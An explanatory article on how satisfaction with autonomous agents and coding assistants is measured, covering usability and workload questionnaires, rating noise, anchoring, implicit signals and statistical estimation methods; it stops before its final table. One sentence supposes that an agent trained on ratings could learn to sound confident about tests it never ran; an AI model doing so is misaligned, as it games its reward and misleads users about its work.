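# Measuring how satisfied people are with autonomous agents, and why their ratings are noisy

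## Operators, agents and ratings: the basic terms

An autonomous agent is a robot or program that carries out a task for someone and has some freedom to choose its own steps. Companies and researchers often ask the people who direct these agents how satisfied they are, and use the answers to compare designs or train the agents. The answers are noisy, meaning that they vary from person to person and from day to day for reasons that may have little to do with the agent.

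Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a login page to a web application. The agent edits files and runs tests for ten minutes, and she gives it four stars out of five. A week later she asks for a similar page for resetting passwords and gives the agent two stars. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar set-up in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that shows users the words "rate the agent's performance" and a row of five stars whenever it finishes a stretch of work.

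She may have given the four because the code was good, because it was ordinary and she had expected worse, or because she gives nearly everything a four. She may have given the two because the code was worse, or because she was in a hurry that day and the code was much the same. We can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right, and most of the terms that follow exist because people needed to distinguish between them.

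### Who gives the rating

The developer is an *operator*, the person who directs, supervises or works with an agent, whether a robot or a program. Some writers use the word more narrowly. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) reserve it for a user who stays in charge throughout and asks the agent only for help, which would exclude somebody who sets a task and leaves the agent to work alone.

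Other people depend on an agent's work without directing it. The international standard on usability, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), counts people who use a system's output as users, along with the people who operate it. Somebody who only receives the output is a *passive user*. Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, in *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of a robot and its operator who find a victim in a collapsed building and send back information that a medical team and structural engineers then work from. The engineers can tell whether that information was good enough to plan a rescue, but not whether the robot was unpleasant to operate.

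An *annotator* is a person paid or recruited to judge an agent's output who has no stake in the task. Annotators often work from a record of what the agent did. The record can show them more than the operator saw, including commands that ran while she wasn't watching, but it may well not show why she wanted the work done or what became of it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has the same limit. It used a model to read transcripts from the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and the researchers could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards. If a developer asks an agent to build a login page, an annotator may be a better judge than she is of whether the page is secure, but can only guess whether she was satisfied.

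### How much the operator does

What an operator can observe depends on how much of the work she does. In *manual control*, which roboticists call teleoperation, the operator moves a joystick and the robot moves in response. *Model-Augmented Haptic Telemanipulation*, a paper on operating robots at a distance, defines two modes in which the robot does more. In *shared control*, the operator still gives continuous input, but the robot checks it, adds to it or translates it into more complicated movements. For example, the robot might hold an object at the right angle while the operator moves it about. In *supervised autonomy*, which the paper calls supervised control, the operator gives an occasional high-level command and the robot handles the sensing and moving in between.

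The kitchen system in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* has three settings with different levels of autonomy. Users control it through an eye tracker and electrical signals from the brain. In the most manual setting, they steer the robot, select objects and command each action. With shared autonomy, they look at a landmark and the robot drives there by itself, but they still choose the objects and actions. With full automation, they pick a food or drink and the robot does everything else.

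Crandall and Goodrich, in *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, define *neglect tolerance* as how a robot's expected performance changes while the operator's attention is elsewhere. They expect a robot under joystick control to get worse quickly once the operator looks away. A robot that can follow a command like "turn left at the next intersection" should manage until it needs another command. A fully autonomous robot should decline very little, although they would not usually expect its best performance to match that of a robot controlled by joystick. High neglect tolerance lets the operator do other work, but she isn't watching the robot while she does it.

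Software agents cover a similar range. Feng and colleagues sort them by the user's role, and imagine one agent, with the same model and tools, helping with the same report on the economic impact of generative AI in each case. An operator, in their narrow sense of the word, plans the research herself and asks the agent for an occasional summary. A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A consultant comments on the plan and requests changes, but may have no way to edit the output directly. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or has reached a step that requires her consent. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Since the model is the same in every version, Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable the agent is.

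Operators also move along the range as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code tend to approve each action before the agent takes it, while experienced users more often let it run and interrupt when something goes wrong, which makes their job more like managing. In agentic coding as Anthropic describes it, people mostly decide what to do and the agent mostly decides how to do it.

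The rater's role affects what she is rating, so the same four-star rating can mean different things. An operator who drives a robot with a joystick is partly rating her own driving. *Human Digital Twin (HDT) Driven Human-Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a kind of supervisory control in which the operator receives only information about the robot's state and a model of the robot, so she is rating what she can infer from them. An approver who has stopped reading the requests she approves, which Feng and colleagues worry could become "meaningless rubber stamping", may know little more about the work than a passive user does.

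### Satisfaction and its neighbours

*Satisfaction* is an operator's own judgement of how well an agent, and working with it, met their needs. ISO defines it in more detail as the extent to which the user's "physical, cognitive and emotional responses" to using something meet the user's needs and expectations. Two developers with different expectations can therefore judge the same work differently without either being mistaken. For example, if an agent works on a login page for ten minutes, a developer who expected the page to take all day may be more satisfied than one who expected it to take a minute.

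ISO defines *usability* as the extent to which specified people can use something to reach specified goals, in a specified context, with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Satisfaction is therefore one component of usability, and a satisfaction score alone does not measure usability as a whole. ISO also treats usability as an outcome of use, not an attribute of the product. On that view, it makes little sense to ask how usable a coding agent is without specifying who is using it and for what.

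*Workload* is the effort, much of it mental, that the work demands from the operator. *Trust* is harder to define, but it is roughly her willingness to rely on the agent when she cannot check everything it does. Steinfeld and colleagues list workload, trust and people's subjective ratings of the work as separate measures. An operator can be delighted with a robot that got through the rubble and still finish the day exhausted. Unlike satisfaction, which is mostly about the last task, trust is mostly about the next one. She can trust a coding agent completely and still be dissatisfied because it is slow.

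*Task performance* is how well the job got done by a standard that does not depend on the operator's opinion, such as the share of a mission completed, the time it took or the number of tests passed. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that work in a web browser, includes a case where performance and satisfaction differ sharply. An older user wants to hire someone through a copy of a freelancing site, and asks the agent to confirm a fixed price before it sends anything. The agent stops before sending the offer. The automatic check counts this as a failure because no offer was sent, but the user gives five out of five. A language model played the user, so the case is not evidence of how real people react, but it illustrates the distinction because the agent did what the user asked and still failed the check.

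It is unclear which of these things the developer's stars expressed. The OpenHands prompt asks about the agent's performance, and Chen and colleagues treat the answers as ratings of satisfaction. That is reasonable, but some users presumably take the question literally and rate the code, while others rate their experience of working with the agent.

### From an experience to a number

An *explicit rating* is a judgement that a person gives on request or by choice, such as a star rating, a questionnaire answer or a thumbs-up. An *implicit signal* is behaviour used to infer satisfaction, such as keeping an agent's edit or repeating a request. Explicit ratings are less direct than they seem, because many things besides the agent's work can affect them.

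An operator's experience includes more than the agent. Steinfeld and colleagues list network delay, training, motivation and stress among the factors that can distort measurements of people working with robots. For example, network delay makes a robot feel clumsy, and the operator may well blame the robot.

The user also has to remember the work she is rating, and one infuriating minute just before the end can colour her memory of an otherwise smooth hour. Chen and colleagues try to rely less on memory by prompting the user for a rating after each *work segment*, the stretch between her command and the moment the agent stops, much as ride-sharing apps prompt for a rating after each ride.

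The operator judges what she remembers by comparing it with something else, perhaps the last agent she used, a human colleague, or the advertised performance. ISO notes that anticipated use can influence satisfaction with actual use. Her standard of comparison can change even when the agent doesn't. After a week of good results, the developer may judge the password page more strictly than the earlier login page.

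A developer who is quite pleased with the agent but slightly annoyed about the tests now has to express that opinion as a whole number of stars. People differ in their *scale use*, meaning their answering habits, such as being lenient, being strict or favoring the ends of the scale, so two developers with the same opinion can give three stars and five.

When a user gives several ratings in one session, Chen and colleagues, rather than the operator, take the mean. This allows finer gradations than whole stars, but it can also give a session rated five and then one the same score as a session that was middling throughout.

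Finally, somebody uses the ratings to choose between agents or to train one. A company might give two versions of an agent to different users and keep the version with the higher average rating. That average measures only satisfaction, so high ratings for login pages are not evidence that the pages are secure. In training, the rating becomes a *reward*, a score that the training process pushes the agent to increase. People can rarely rate everything an agent does in training, so engineers often build a *reward model*, which learns to predict human judgements, and train the agent on its predictions. The agent may then get better at whatever earns high ratings, which could include sounding confident about tests it never ran.

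### Error, bias and real change

Bathroom scales can illustrate the remaining terms. Someone who weighs themselves five times in a minute may get readings that differ by a few hundred grams. This is *random error*, variation with no consistent direction, which shrinks as more readings are averaged. If the dial sits two kilos too high, every reading is two kilos too high, and so is the average of a thousand readings. This is *bias*, error with a consistent direction, which averaging does not remove. Averaging many readings can even make bias harder to suspect, because the result looks steady.

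*Reliability* is the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from real differences in the thing being measured. It depends on the group being measured as well as the instrument. Bathroom scales whose readings scatter by half a kilo are reliable for a family of adults and toddlers, whose weights differ by much more than that, but close to useless for ranking a dozen jockeys who all weigh within half a kilo of each other. A constant error, such as reading two kilos heavy for everyone, does not reduce reliability. *Validity* is the degree to which a score measures what people say it measures. Even good scales can lack validity if someone uses body weight as a measure of fitness.

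The reliability of a rating question depends on which agents it has to tell apart, so a claim that it is reliable should specify them. With the same operators and wording, star ratings that easily separate a very poor coding agent from a good one may fail to separate two good ones. Whether differences in how people use the scale count as bias or random error also depends on which ratings are being considered. A lenient developer's own ratings are biased because her leniency always pushes them up. Across a large group, lenient and strict raters partly offset each other, so their habits behave more like random error. But if most of the lenient raters use one of two agents being compared, the comparison is biased.

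A reading can also change because the person on the scales has gained weight, which is not an error. Similarly, a rating can change because the person's underlying opinion has changed. *Stability* is the degree to which that opinion stays the same between two occasions. The developer's drop from four stars to two may reflect a real change of mind about the agent, worse work on the second page, or only random error. We can't tell which from her two ratings, because the task changed along with the day. If she had looked at the login page again after a week and given the same work two stars, the agent's work could not explain the difference, but it would still be unclear whether her opinion had changed or only her answer.

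## Asking operators directly: questionnaires and star ratings

It was unclear what the developer was rating when she gave her coding agent four stars. A questionnaire reduces that ambiguity by asking the operator to respond to several specific statements or questions and combining her answers into a score. But three of the best-known questionnaires in research on people and automation measure usability, workload and trust, and an operator can give favorable answers to any of them without being satisfied.

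### The System Usability Scale

Brooke (1995), in *SUS*, presents the System Usability Scale, a ten-statement form he developed at the computer company Digital Equipment. He wanted a short form because the people filling it in had just spent 20 minutes to an hour on software exercises without help, and some were very frustrated by then. He thought they probably wouldn't finish a questionnaire of more than 25 questions.

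To choose the statements, Brooke had 20 colleagues rate two programs against 50 candidate statements. People generally agreed that one program was really easy to use and that the other was almost impossible to use, even for highly skilled users. He kept the statements that drew the most extreme responses. Favourable and unfavourable statements alternate on the form so that people have to read each one before they answer.

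The operator marks each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A favourable statement earns her mark minus 1, and an unfavourable one earns 5 minus her mark. Every statement therefore contributes between 0 and 4 points, and more points always mean a better opinion. Suppose the developer fills in the form after the agent has built her login page:

| Statement, in short | Her mark | Calculation | Points |
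|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Would like to use it often | 4 | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| 2. Needlessly complex | 2 | 5 − 2 | 3 |
| 3. Easy to use | 4 | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| 4. Would need technical support | 1 | 5 − 1 | 4 |
| 5. Functions fit together well | 3 | 3 − 1 | 2 |
| 6. Too inconsistent | 4 | 5 − 4 | 1 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 4 | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| 8. Cumbersome | 2 | 5 − 2 | 3 |
| 9. Felt confident using it | 3 | 3 − 1 | 2 |
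| 10. Had a lot to learn first | 2 | 5 − 2 | 3 |

Her points add up to 27 out of a possible 40, and multiplying by 2.5 gives a score of 67.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. That is close to the average of 68 reported in *SUStisfied?*, an article from UXPA, a professional association for user-experience specialists.

An operator who strongly agreed with all ten statements without reading them would score 50, as would one who marked 3 throughout. The alternation therefore stops a habit of agreeing from raising the score. But nobody can identify such a form from its score alone, because an operator with mixed opinions could also score 50. Brooke warns against interpreting the individual answers, which he considers meaningless on their own.

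Of the ten statements in the System Usability Scale, the one about wanting to use the system often probably comes closest to measuring satisfaction. None of them covers the quality of the work. That may be a bigger omission for an agent than for the office software of the 1980s, because the operator hands the work itself over to the agent. An agent that is easy to instruct but writes poor code could still score well.

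### Workload, trust and satisfaction

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures workload. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland reviewed ratings of ten possible components of workload from 16 experiments, ranging from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation. The finished index has six scales. According to NASA's manual, operators rate the task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own effort, frustration and performance. Each rating becomes a number from 0 to 100. Higher numbers mean more load or, for performance, a worse result.

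The operator also picks the scale in each of the 15 possible pairs that contributed more to her workload. The number of times she picks a scale, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight. To get the overall score, the researcher multiplies each rating by its weight, adds up the results and divides by 15.

For example, the operator of a search robot might rate mental demand at 80, frustration at 70, time pressure at 60, effort at 50, performance at 40 and physical demand at 10. If her choices give these scales weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the weighted ratings add up to 1,000 and her workload score is about 67. A plain average of the six ratings would be about 52. The weighted score is higher because it leaves out her low rating for physical demand.

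The index mentions satisfaction once, in the performance scale: "How satisfied were you with your performance in accomplishing these goals?" The question is about the operator's performance, not the robot's, so an operator who completed a mission despite a terrible robot might be very satisfied.

Lower workload can also have drawbacks. In *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025), people guided a robot around a simulated office while doing a second task. Either the operator or the robot decided when to switch between manual control and monitoring. When the robot decided, operators had less workload and the task went more efficiently, but the operators were less aware of the situation.

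Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) presented a widely used trust questionnaire in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. They based it on words related to trust rather than on people's experience of any machine. Seven graduate students in linguistics and English helped them assemble 96 words related to trust or distrust. Another 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, and participants in a third experiment judged how similar pairs of words were. Words that rated high for trust nearly always rated low for distrust, with a correlation of about −.95, so Jian and colleagues treated the two as opposites. They derived 12 statements from clusters of similar words, including "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system".

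The expert reviewers in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) found it unclear whether anyone had tested the scale's statements during development, since participants had only judged words. They also thought the clusters behind the scale resembled those for trust between people. If so, that could explain why operators have to say whether a robot behaves "in an underhanded manner".

Some questionnaires do ask about satisfaction. QUEST, the Quebec User Evaluation of Satisfaction with Assistive Technology, is for people who use devices such as wheelchairs. In its second version, they rate from 1 to 5 their satisfaction with eight aspects of the device, such as its weight and safety, and four aspects of the related service, such as repairs. The After-Scenario Questionnaire has only three items. After a task, people rate on a seven-point scale their satisfaction with how easy it was,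 how long it took and the help or documentation available.

QUEST could suit someone who eats with the help of a robot arm, but it includes a rating of the device's weight, which doesn't apply to a coding agent. The After-Scenario Questionnaire transfers more easily to software agents, although its question about how easy the task was is odd for a developer who typed one sentence and left the agent to do the work.

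### Cronbach's alpha

Anyone who adds ten answers together needs some reason to think that they belong together. The usual check is *Cronbach's alpha*, which compares how much people's totals vary with how much their answers to each item vary. For a questionnaire with $k$ items,

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\text{sum of the item variances}}{\text{variance of the totals}}\right)$$

where variance is a measure of spread. Suppose there are ten items, each with a variance of 1. If the answers are unrelated, high marks on some items tend to cancel low marks on others. The totals then have a variance of 10, and alpha is 0. If everyone who marks one item high marks all of them high to the same degree, the totals have a variance of 100 and alpha is 1. With a correlation of .5 between each pair of items, the variance is 55 and alpha is about .91.

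UXPA considers reliability above .7 acceptable for usability questionnaires and recommends more than .9 for tests with major consequences, such as IQ tests. Brooke's original paper on the System Usability Scale reported neither a reliability figure nor a formal test of validity, according to the checklist in HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025). UXPA cites a later, larger study that found a reliability of .92 for the SUS.

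Brooke reported that answers to his chosen items correlated strongly, at between .7 and .9, ignoring whether the items were worded positively or negatively. But he had picked items that produced extreme responses to two programs, one very easy to use and one nearly impossible. If he pooled the ratings of both programs, which is unclear from the paper, almost any two items with different ratings for the two programs would correlate. The same items might correlate much less for two decent coding agents.

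A high alpha is not evidence that a scale measures the right thing. A form titled "Satisfaction" that contained ten rewordings of "the agent was polite" would probably have a very high alpha, but it would measure politeness. Alpha also goes up with anything that affects all of a person's answers on the day. If a slow network annoys some operators and they mark the agent down on every item, the answers become more consistent.

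A high alpha also doesn't show that the items measure only one thing. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), McGrath, Lack and colleagues tested the trust scale of Jian and colleagues on 270 people who read a description of a self-driving car, a medical app or a virtual assistant for choosing phone plans. Alpha was .94, but they found two groups of items whose answers tended to go together, one with most of the negative statements and the other with the positive statements. Trust and distrust may be partly separate opinions, or people may simply respond differently to negative wording.

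To test the questionnaire's validity, McGrath and colleagues had some participants read that the system had served them well before and others that it had served them badly. The bad phone assistant, for instance, had recommended a plan with poor reception and too little data, and the user was stuck with it for six months. For all three systems, trust was 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher among people who read the good version. The trust scores also predicted whether people intended to follow the system's recommendations.

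This is better evidence than alpha, but the test was easy because each system had a good version and a terrible one, and the participants had read about the systems without operating them. The study also validated a scale for trust rather than satisfaction. Comparable studies of satisfaction or usability scales for AI agents seem scarce, so a researcher who gives the System Usability Scale to an agent's operators is relying mostly on the scale's record with other software.

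### Ten questions or one star

Long questionnaires interrupt people, so researchers usually give the 12-item trust scale only at the end of a task, according to McGrath and colleagues, who made a three-item version for studies that need to ask repeatedly. NASA reduced its index from nine scales to six, partly because nine were impractical in simulators and real operations. A star rating takes a second or two, so OpenHands can ask for one after every stretch of work.

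More questions can provide more detail. From the six workload ratings, a researcher might learn that an operator's trouble was time pressure rather than frustration, which one overall rating couldn't show. But Brooke's ten-question form gives the researcher only one usable number if he is right that its individual answers mean nothing on their own.

The System Usability Scale is finer than a star rating, with 41 possible scores compared with five for stars and two for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If most users would give one agent four stars and another five, nearly all of them might give both agents a thumbs-up.

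Averaging several answers also reduces random error, though how much this helps depends on the purpose. If a single question has a reliability of .5, half the variation in its answers comes from real differences between operators' opinions. The average of ten such questions has a reliability of about .91, provided that the errors are independent. This helps a lot when the goal is to learn what one particular operator thinks.

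Asking each operator more questions helps less when comparing the average ratings of two agents, because operators' opinions really do differ and extra questions don't change that. In this example, asking 182 operators one question gives as precise an average as asking 100 operators ten questions. A company with many users may therefore do better with star ratings, as long as the users who respond are typical of the rest.

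A single question also leaves each person to decide what it covers, as with the OpenHands stars. NASA found that some people think of workload mainly as time pressure, and others as effort or frustration. Its manual reports that the weighted score varies substantially less from person to person than a single overall rating of workload. Averaging a single rating over more users won't reveal how most of them interpreted the question.

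### Rating formats and displayed numbers

The way people enter a rating can also affect it. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, tested four rating formats on replies from three chatbots to 50 Reddit conversations. For each format, they recruited 40 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to rate how readable and coherent the replies were.

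One group rated the replies on a six-point scale. A second gave each reply a number from 0 to 999, knowing that a human-written reply counted as 100. A third did the same, except that a program calculated a separate value for each human-written reply instead of counting them all as 100. The fourth ranked the replies from best to worst.

Santhanam and Shaikh measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the things people are rating rather than differences between raters or random error. In the version below, agreement falls if one rater is stricter than another, even when both prefer the same replies.

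| Format | Readability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | .59 | .77 |
| Free number, human reply fixed at 100 | .95 | .92 |
| Free number, calculated value for human reply | .83 | .81 |
| Ranking | .75 | .80 |

The six-point scale comes out worst, but much of the disagreement was about how strictly to rate. In a version of the measure that ignores strictness, its figures rise to .75 and .83, level with ranking for readability and slightly better than ranking for coherence. Ranking doesn't improve under this version, because a ranking can't be strict or lenient. The format with a fixed 100 clearly does best, although its .95 is the only figure the paper marks as missing its threshold for statistical significance.

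With that format, however, people's ratings of readability and coherence were also much more strongly correlated (.79, compared with .10 on the six-point scale). Santhanam and Shaikh suspected *anchoring*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a piece of information such as a number on the screen. Two raters who both stay close to 100 will agree even if they haven't read the replies carefully.

A follow-up, *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020), divided 77 raters into four groups of 18 to 22. The groups differed in whether raters saw the human reply with its value of 100, and in whether the questions about readability and coherence appeared together or on separate screens.

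The anchor pulled ratings towards 100, raising the average from 58.9 to 72.9 when the questions appeared together and from 61.3 to 69.0 when they appeared on separate screens. Agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, also mostly rose. With the questions together, it increased from .74 to .92 for readability and from .76 to .86 for coherence. On separate screens, it fell from .87 to .84 for readability but rose from .15 to .73 for coherence.

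If the number 100 caused the extra agreement, that agreement is partly a shared bias, which more raters would not remove. But raters also saw a human reply, which may have given them a better idea of what a coherent answer looked like. Santhanam and colleagues always showed the two together, so they could not tell which one caused the extra agreement.

In both studies, people who finished faster agreed with each other more, although Santhanam and Shaikh had expected the opposite. With the calculated reference values, for example, agreement on readability was .81 among faster raters and .51 among slower ones.

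This result is weaker than it sounds. Santhanam and Shaikh write that faster raters agreed more on the six-point scale, but their own figures show higher agreement among the slower raters on three of the four measures. There were also more fast raters than slow ones, and averages over larger groups are more reliable. The intraclass correlations seem to describe such group averages, since they are always higher for all 40 raters together than for either the fast or the slow raters alone. If that is right, the slower group's .51 would rise to about .63 with as many raters as the faster group, which explains only part of the gap to .81.

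Two tables in the follow-up swap the sizes of the fast and slow groups. They agree only for the condition with an anchor and both questions together, where each group had 11 people. In that condition, the faster raters were slightly ahead on readability (.86 to .83) and further ahead on coherence (.79 to .68).

Perhaps quick raters rely on a first impression that most people share, while slower ones notice different things. Some slow raters may have taken a break, since the time recorded in the 2019 study ran from the start of the task to the end. Either way, it would be a mistake to throw out slow answers just because they agree less with the rest.

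The raters were all annotators judging other people's conversations, so the results may not carry over to operators rating their own work with an agent. High agreement also isn't clearly desirable for satisfaction, because operators with different needs may be judging different things, while annotators who disagree about whether a sentence is readable are presumably judging the same thing.

### When separate answers move together

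Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, found that users' answers to separate questionnaire items often rise and fall together, even though the items are meant to distinguish between an agent's qualities. In one dataset, where people had worked with an agent on travel plans, data analysis or research summaries, ratings of the outcome, the agent and the communication all correlated with each other at about .6.

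In another dataset, 42 students used the language model GPT-5.1 to analyse data. Their ratings of its usefulness correlated with their ratings of its speed (.67) and with their confidence in the result (.56). The correlation between speed and confidence was only .26, which could be due to chance.

One possible cause is the *halo effect*, in which a general impression affects judgements of particular qualities. A developer delighted that the login page works may also remember the agent as fast and its messages as clear. The halo effect would also raise alpha. Three items that correlate with each other at .6 have an alpha of about .82, which is comfortably acceptable by UXPA's standard even if the items are supposed to measure three different things.

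Ratings of different qualities may be correlated for other reasons. Agents that communicate well may actually produce better work, because they find out what the user wants. Some people also give high marks to everything, which would produce correlations even if their impression of one quality didn't affect how they rated another.

One comparison in the same data makes a halo more plausible. Imai and colleagues had a language model score the finished work against a written standard, and they checked some of its scores against human ones. In the sessions with agents, users' ratings of the outcome correlated at only .14 with the model's scores, but at .60 with their own ratings of the agent. That pattern could also arise if the written standard rewards things users don't care about, such as flight numbers in a travel plan.

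An experiment could separate these explanations better. Researchers could give two groups of developers identical code from an agent, but show one group friendlier progress messages. If that group rated the code itself more highly, the friendliness must have affected their judgement.

Even questionnaire items that correlate can be affected differently by the same factor. In the sessions with agents, Imai and colleagues compared users whose finished work was of similar quality. Those who had needed to write and read more tended to be less satisfied (a correlation of −.24) but rated the outcome about the same (−.04). Averaging the two ratings would have partly hidden the users' extra effort.

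## Estimating satisfaction from behaviour and from models

Most operators never rate the agent. OpenHands asks its users for a star rating after every stretch of work, but only about 5% of interactions get one, according to Chen and colleagues. Asking more insistently would annoy people. In *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (2020), Park, Yuan and colleagues had Amazon's voice assistant Alexa ask "Did I answer your question?" after only about one request in 10,000.

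Companies therefore try to estimate how users who left no rating would have rated the agent. They can look at what people did, train a model on the few ratings available, or ask a language model to rate the agent as the user would.

### PARADISE

An early method dealt with programs that people talked to, for instance to look up train times. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, a 1997 paper from AT&T Labs, start with conversations that users have rated. A linear regression then finds the weights on task success and on various costs that best predict the ratings:

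$$\text{performance} = \alpha\, N(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\, N(c_i)$$

Here $\kappa$ is task success, each $c_i$ is a measure to be minimised, such as the number of turns in the conversation, and $\alpha$ and $w_i$ are weights. $N$ converts each measure into standard deviations above or below its average, so that it makes sense to add them.

Suppose the regression gives task success a weight of 0.5 and the number of turns a weight of −0.3. A conversation one standard deviation above average on success and two above on turns scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.1. The agent did the job well but took so many turns that the user was probably slightly less satisfied than average.

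The symbol $\kappa$ stands for *Cohen's kappa*, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. If an agent gets 90% of the details of a journey right and guessing would get 50%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The correction makes it fairer to compare an agent that chooses between two stations with one that chooses among hundreds.

Once the researchers have the weights, they can score new conversations without asking anyone for a rating. But they still need to know the right answers, which is easy for a train enquiry and hard for a login page that a developer could reasonably build in many ways. The 2021 review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* notes that people now use PARADISE much less because chatbots have become too complex for it.

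A single set of weights may not suit every task either. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues, 2016) found that completing the task mattered a great deal when people wanted to make a phone call, while effort was the key factor when they were planning a night out. Satisfaction with the whole task also couldn't be reduced to satisfaction with each query.

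### One behaviour, several meanings

Behaviour is easier to collect than ratings, but what it means depends on the task. Park and colleagues mention 30 seconds of playback as a common sign that someone is satisfied with their music. For directions, they suggest about 15 seconds without a cancellation or a change of destination, and for tickets, about five minutes without a cancellation. They didn't test these signals, and some of the times look too short. A driver may need much longer than 15 seconds to notice a wrong route.

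Repeating a request often means that the agent failed the first time, but someone who asks for the same song every morning presumably likes it. The length of a reply is ambiguous too. A long reply to a social chatbot may well show interest, but a long reply to a coding agent is often a list of things to fix. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used the length and sentiment of people's replies, among other signals, to judge a social chatbot's messages. Human evaluators preferred new versions of the chatbot trained on these signals.

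The OpenHands data clearly illustrate the problem. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned new conversations to different versions of the agent. In rated sessions, users sent an average of 19.2 messages to the standard version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4. They sent 13.5 to a version that ran on GPT-5, and 13.2 to one that ran on Claude but showed them its plan. Yet users rated the GPT-5 version lower than the standard one, and the version with a visible plan higher.

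Chen and colleagues interpret the drop with GPT-5 as people giving up. They also report that users sent more messages when they could see the plan, and they take this as a sign of greater engagement. But their table shows a decrease in messages, which could be due to chance (p = .07). If the decrease is real, perhaps people who could see the plan had less to correct.

Park and colleagues studied a sample of 7,447 Alexa exchanges, in which 36.5% of the responses to the question were something other than yes or no, most commonly silence. Trained annotators judged most of the silent exchanges satisfactory.

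When users did say yes or no, the annotators agreed with them 97.4% of the time, but a kappa of .79 implies that chance alone would have produced about 88% agreement. If users and annotators were about equally positive, roughly 93% of the answers must have been yes. One reason for so many yeses is that Alexa doesn't ask people who interrupt it or tell it to stop, and those people are often dissatisfied.

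Park and colleagues therefore combined several sources. If the user answers the question, their system uses that answer. If not, it uses a prediction from a model trained on about a million user answers, provided that the model's confidence is high and the request is a kind that Alexa asks users about. Otherwise, it uses a model trained on about 400,000 annotator judgements.

In a test, the fallback model alone found only 47% of the dissatisfying exchanges, while the combined system found 60%. The share of warnings that were correct also rose, from 77% to 81%. But users who interrupted an exchange never said whether they were satisfied, so the test used annotators' judgements as the correct answers for those exchanges. It therefore doesn't measure how well the system predicts the satisfaction of people who interrupt.

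### PULSE

Satisfaction with coding agents is harder to estimate, because the record of one session can be extremely long and there are few ratings to learn from. Chen and colleagues applied their solution, PULSE, to over 36,000 OpenHands sessions by about 15,000 users. Of these sessions, 1,747 had at least one rating, and the average rating was 4.07 stars. Most users who gave ratings did so in only one session.

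They reduced each session to 15 features instead of giving a model the whole record. Language models generated patterns that might distinguish sessions with high and low ratings, and experts merged and refined them. Two features are the sentiment and number of the user's messages. Eight describe the task and the agent's failures, such as misunderstanding the request, testing too little or adding things nobody asked for. The last five record whether the session included certain commands for git, the tool developers use to save and share versions of their code.

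A language model looked for the failures only in what the user had written. If the agent made a serious mistake and the user left without mentioning it, the session would probably count as free of failures. This may be why rated sessions with GPT-5 had fewer apparent misunderstandings than those with Claude Sonnet 4 (18% compared with 28%) and less unfinished work (35% compared with 46%), although users were less satisfied with GPT-5. GPT-5 may also have made fewer of these mistakes.

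The best predictor was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its predictions had a correlation of .29 with the users' ratings and were off by 1.02 stars on average. Because the ratings averaged 4.07, guessing five stars every time would have been off by only 0.93 on average, but it would not have distinguished good sessions from bad ones. Sentiment and *pushing* code (sending it to a shared copy of the project) were the most informative features.

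Three language models that read the full records did worse, with correlations of .14 to .23 and average errors of 1.7 to 2.05 stars. They also gave lower ratings than the users did, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, rarely gave five stars.

### Prediction-powered inference

Predictions this weak can't replace ratings, but they can make an average of ratings more precise. PULSE does this with *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method from 2023. For each version of the agent, the estimate of average satisfaction is

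$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{unrated}} - \bar{f}_{\text{rated}}\right)$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the average rating, $\bar{f}_{\text{unrated}}$ and $\bar{f}_{\text{rated}}$ are the average predictions for sessions without and with ratings, and $\lambda$ is a weight that depends on how closely predictions follow ratings.

Suppose the sessions that users rated averaged 4.1 stars. The model predicts an average of 4.0 for those sessions and 3.8 for the unrated ones, and the weight is 0.8. The estimate is 4.1 + 0.8 × (3.8 − 4.0) = 3.94. The rated sessions seem to have been slightly better than the rest, so the method lowers the average.

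The model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. If every prediction were half a star too high, both average predictions would be too, and the difference between them would stay the same. A useless model should get a weight near zero, which leaves the ordinary average.

Chen and colleagues compared pairs of agents in four experiments. The memory experiment changed how soon the agent summarised older parts of a conversation. In the table, the ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. If a range includes zero, the difference could easily be due to chance.

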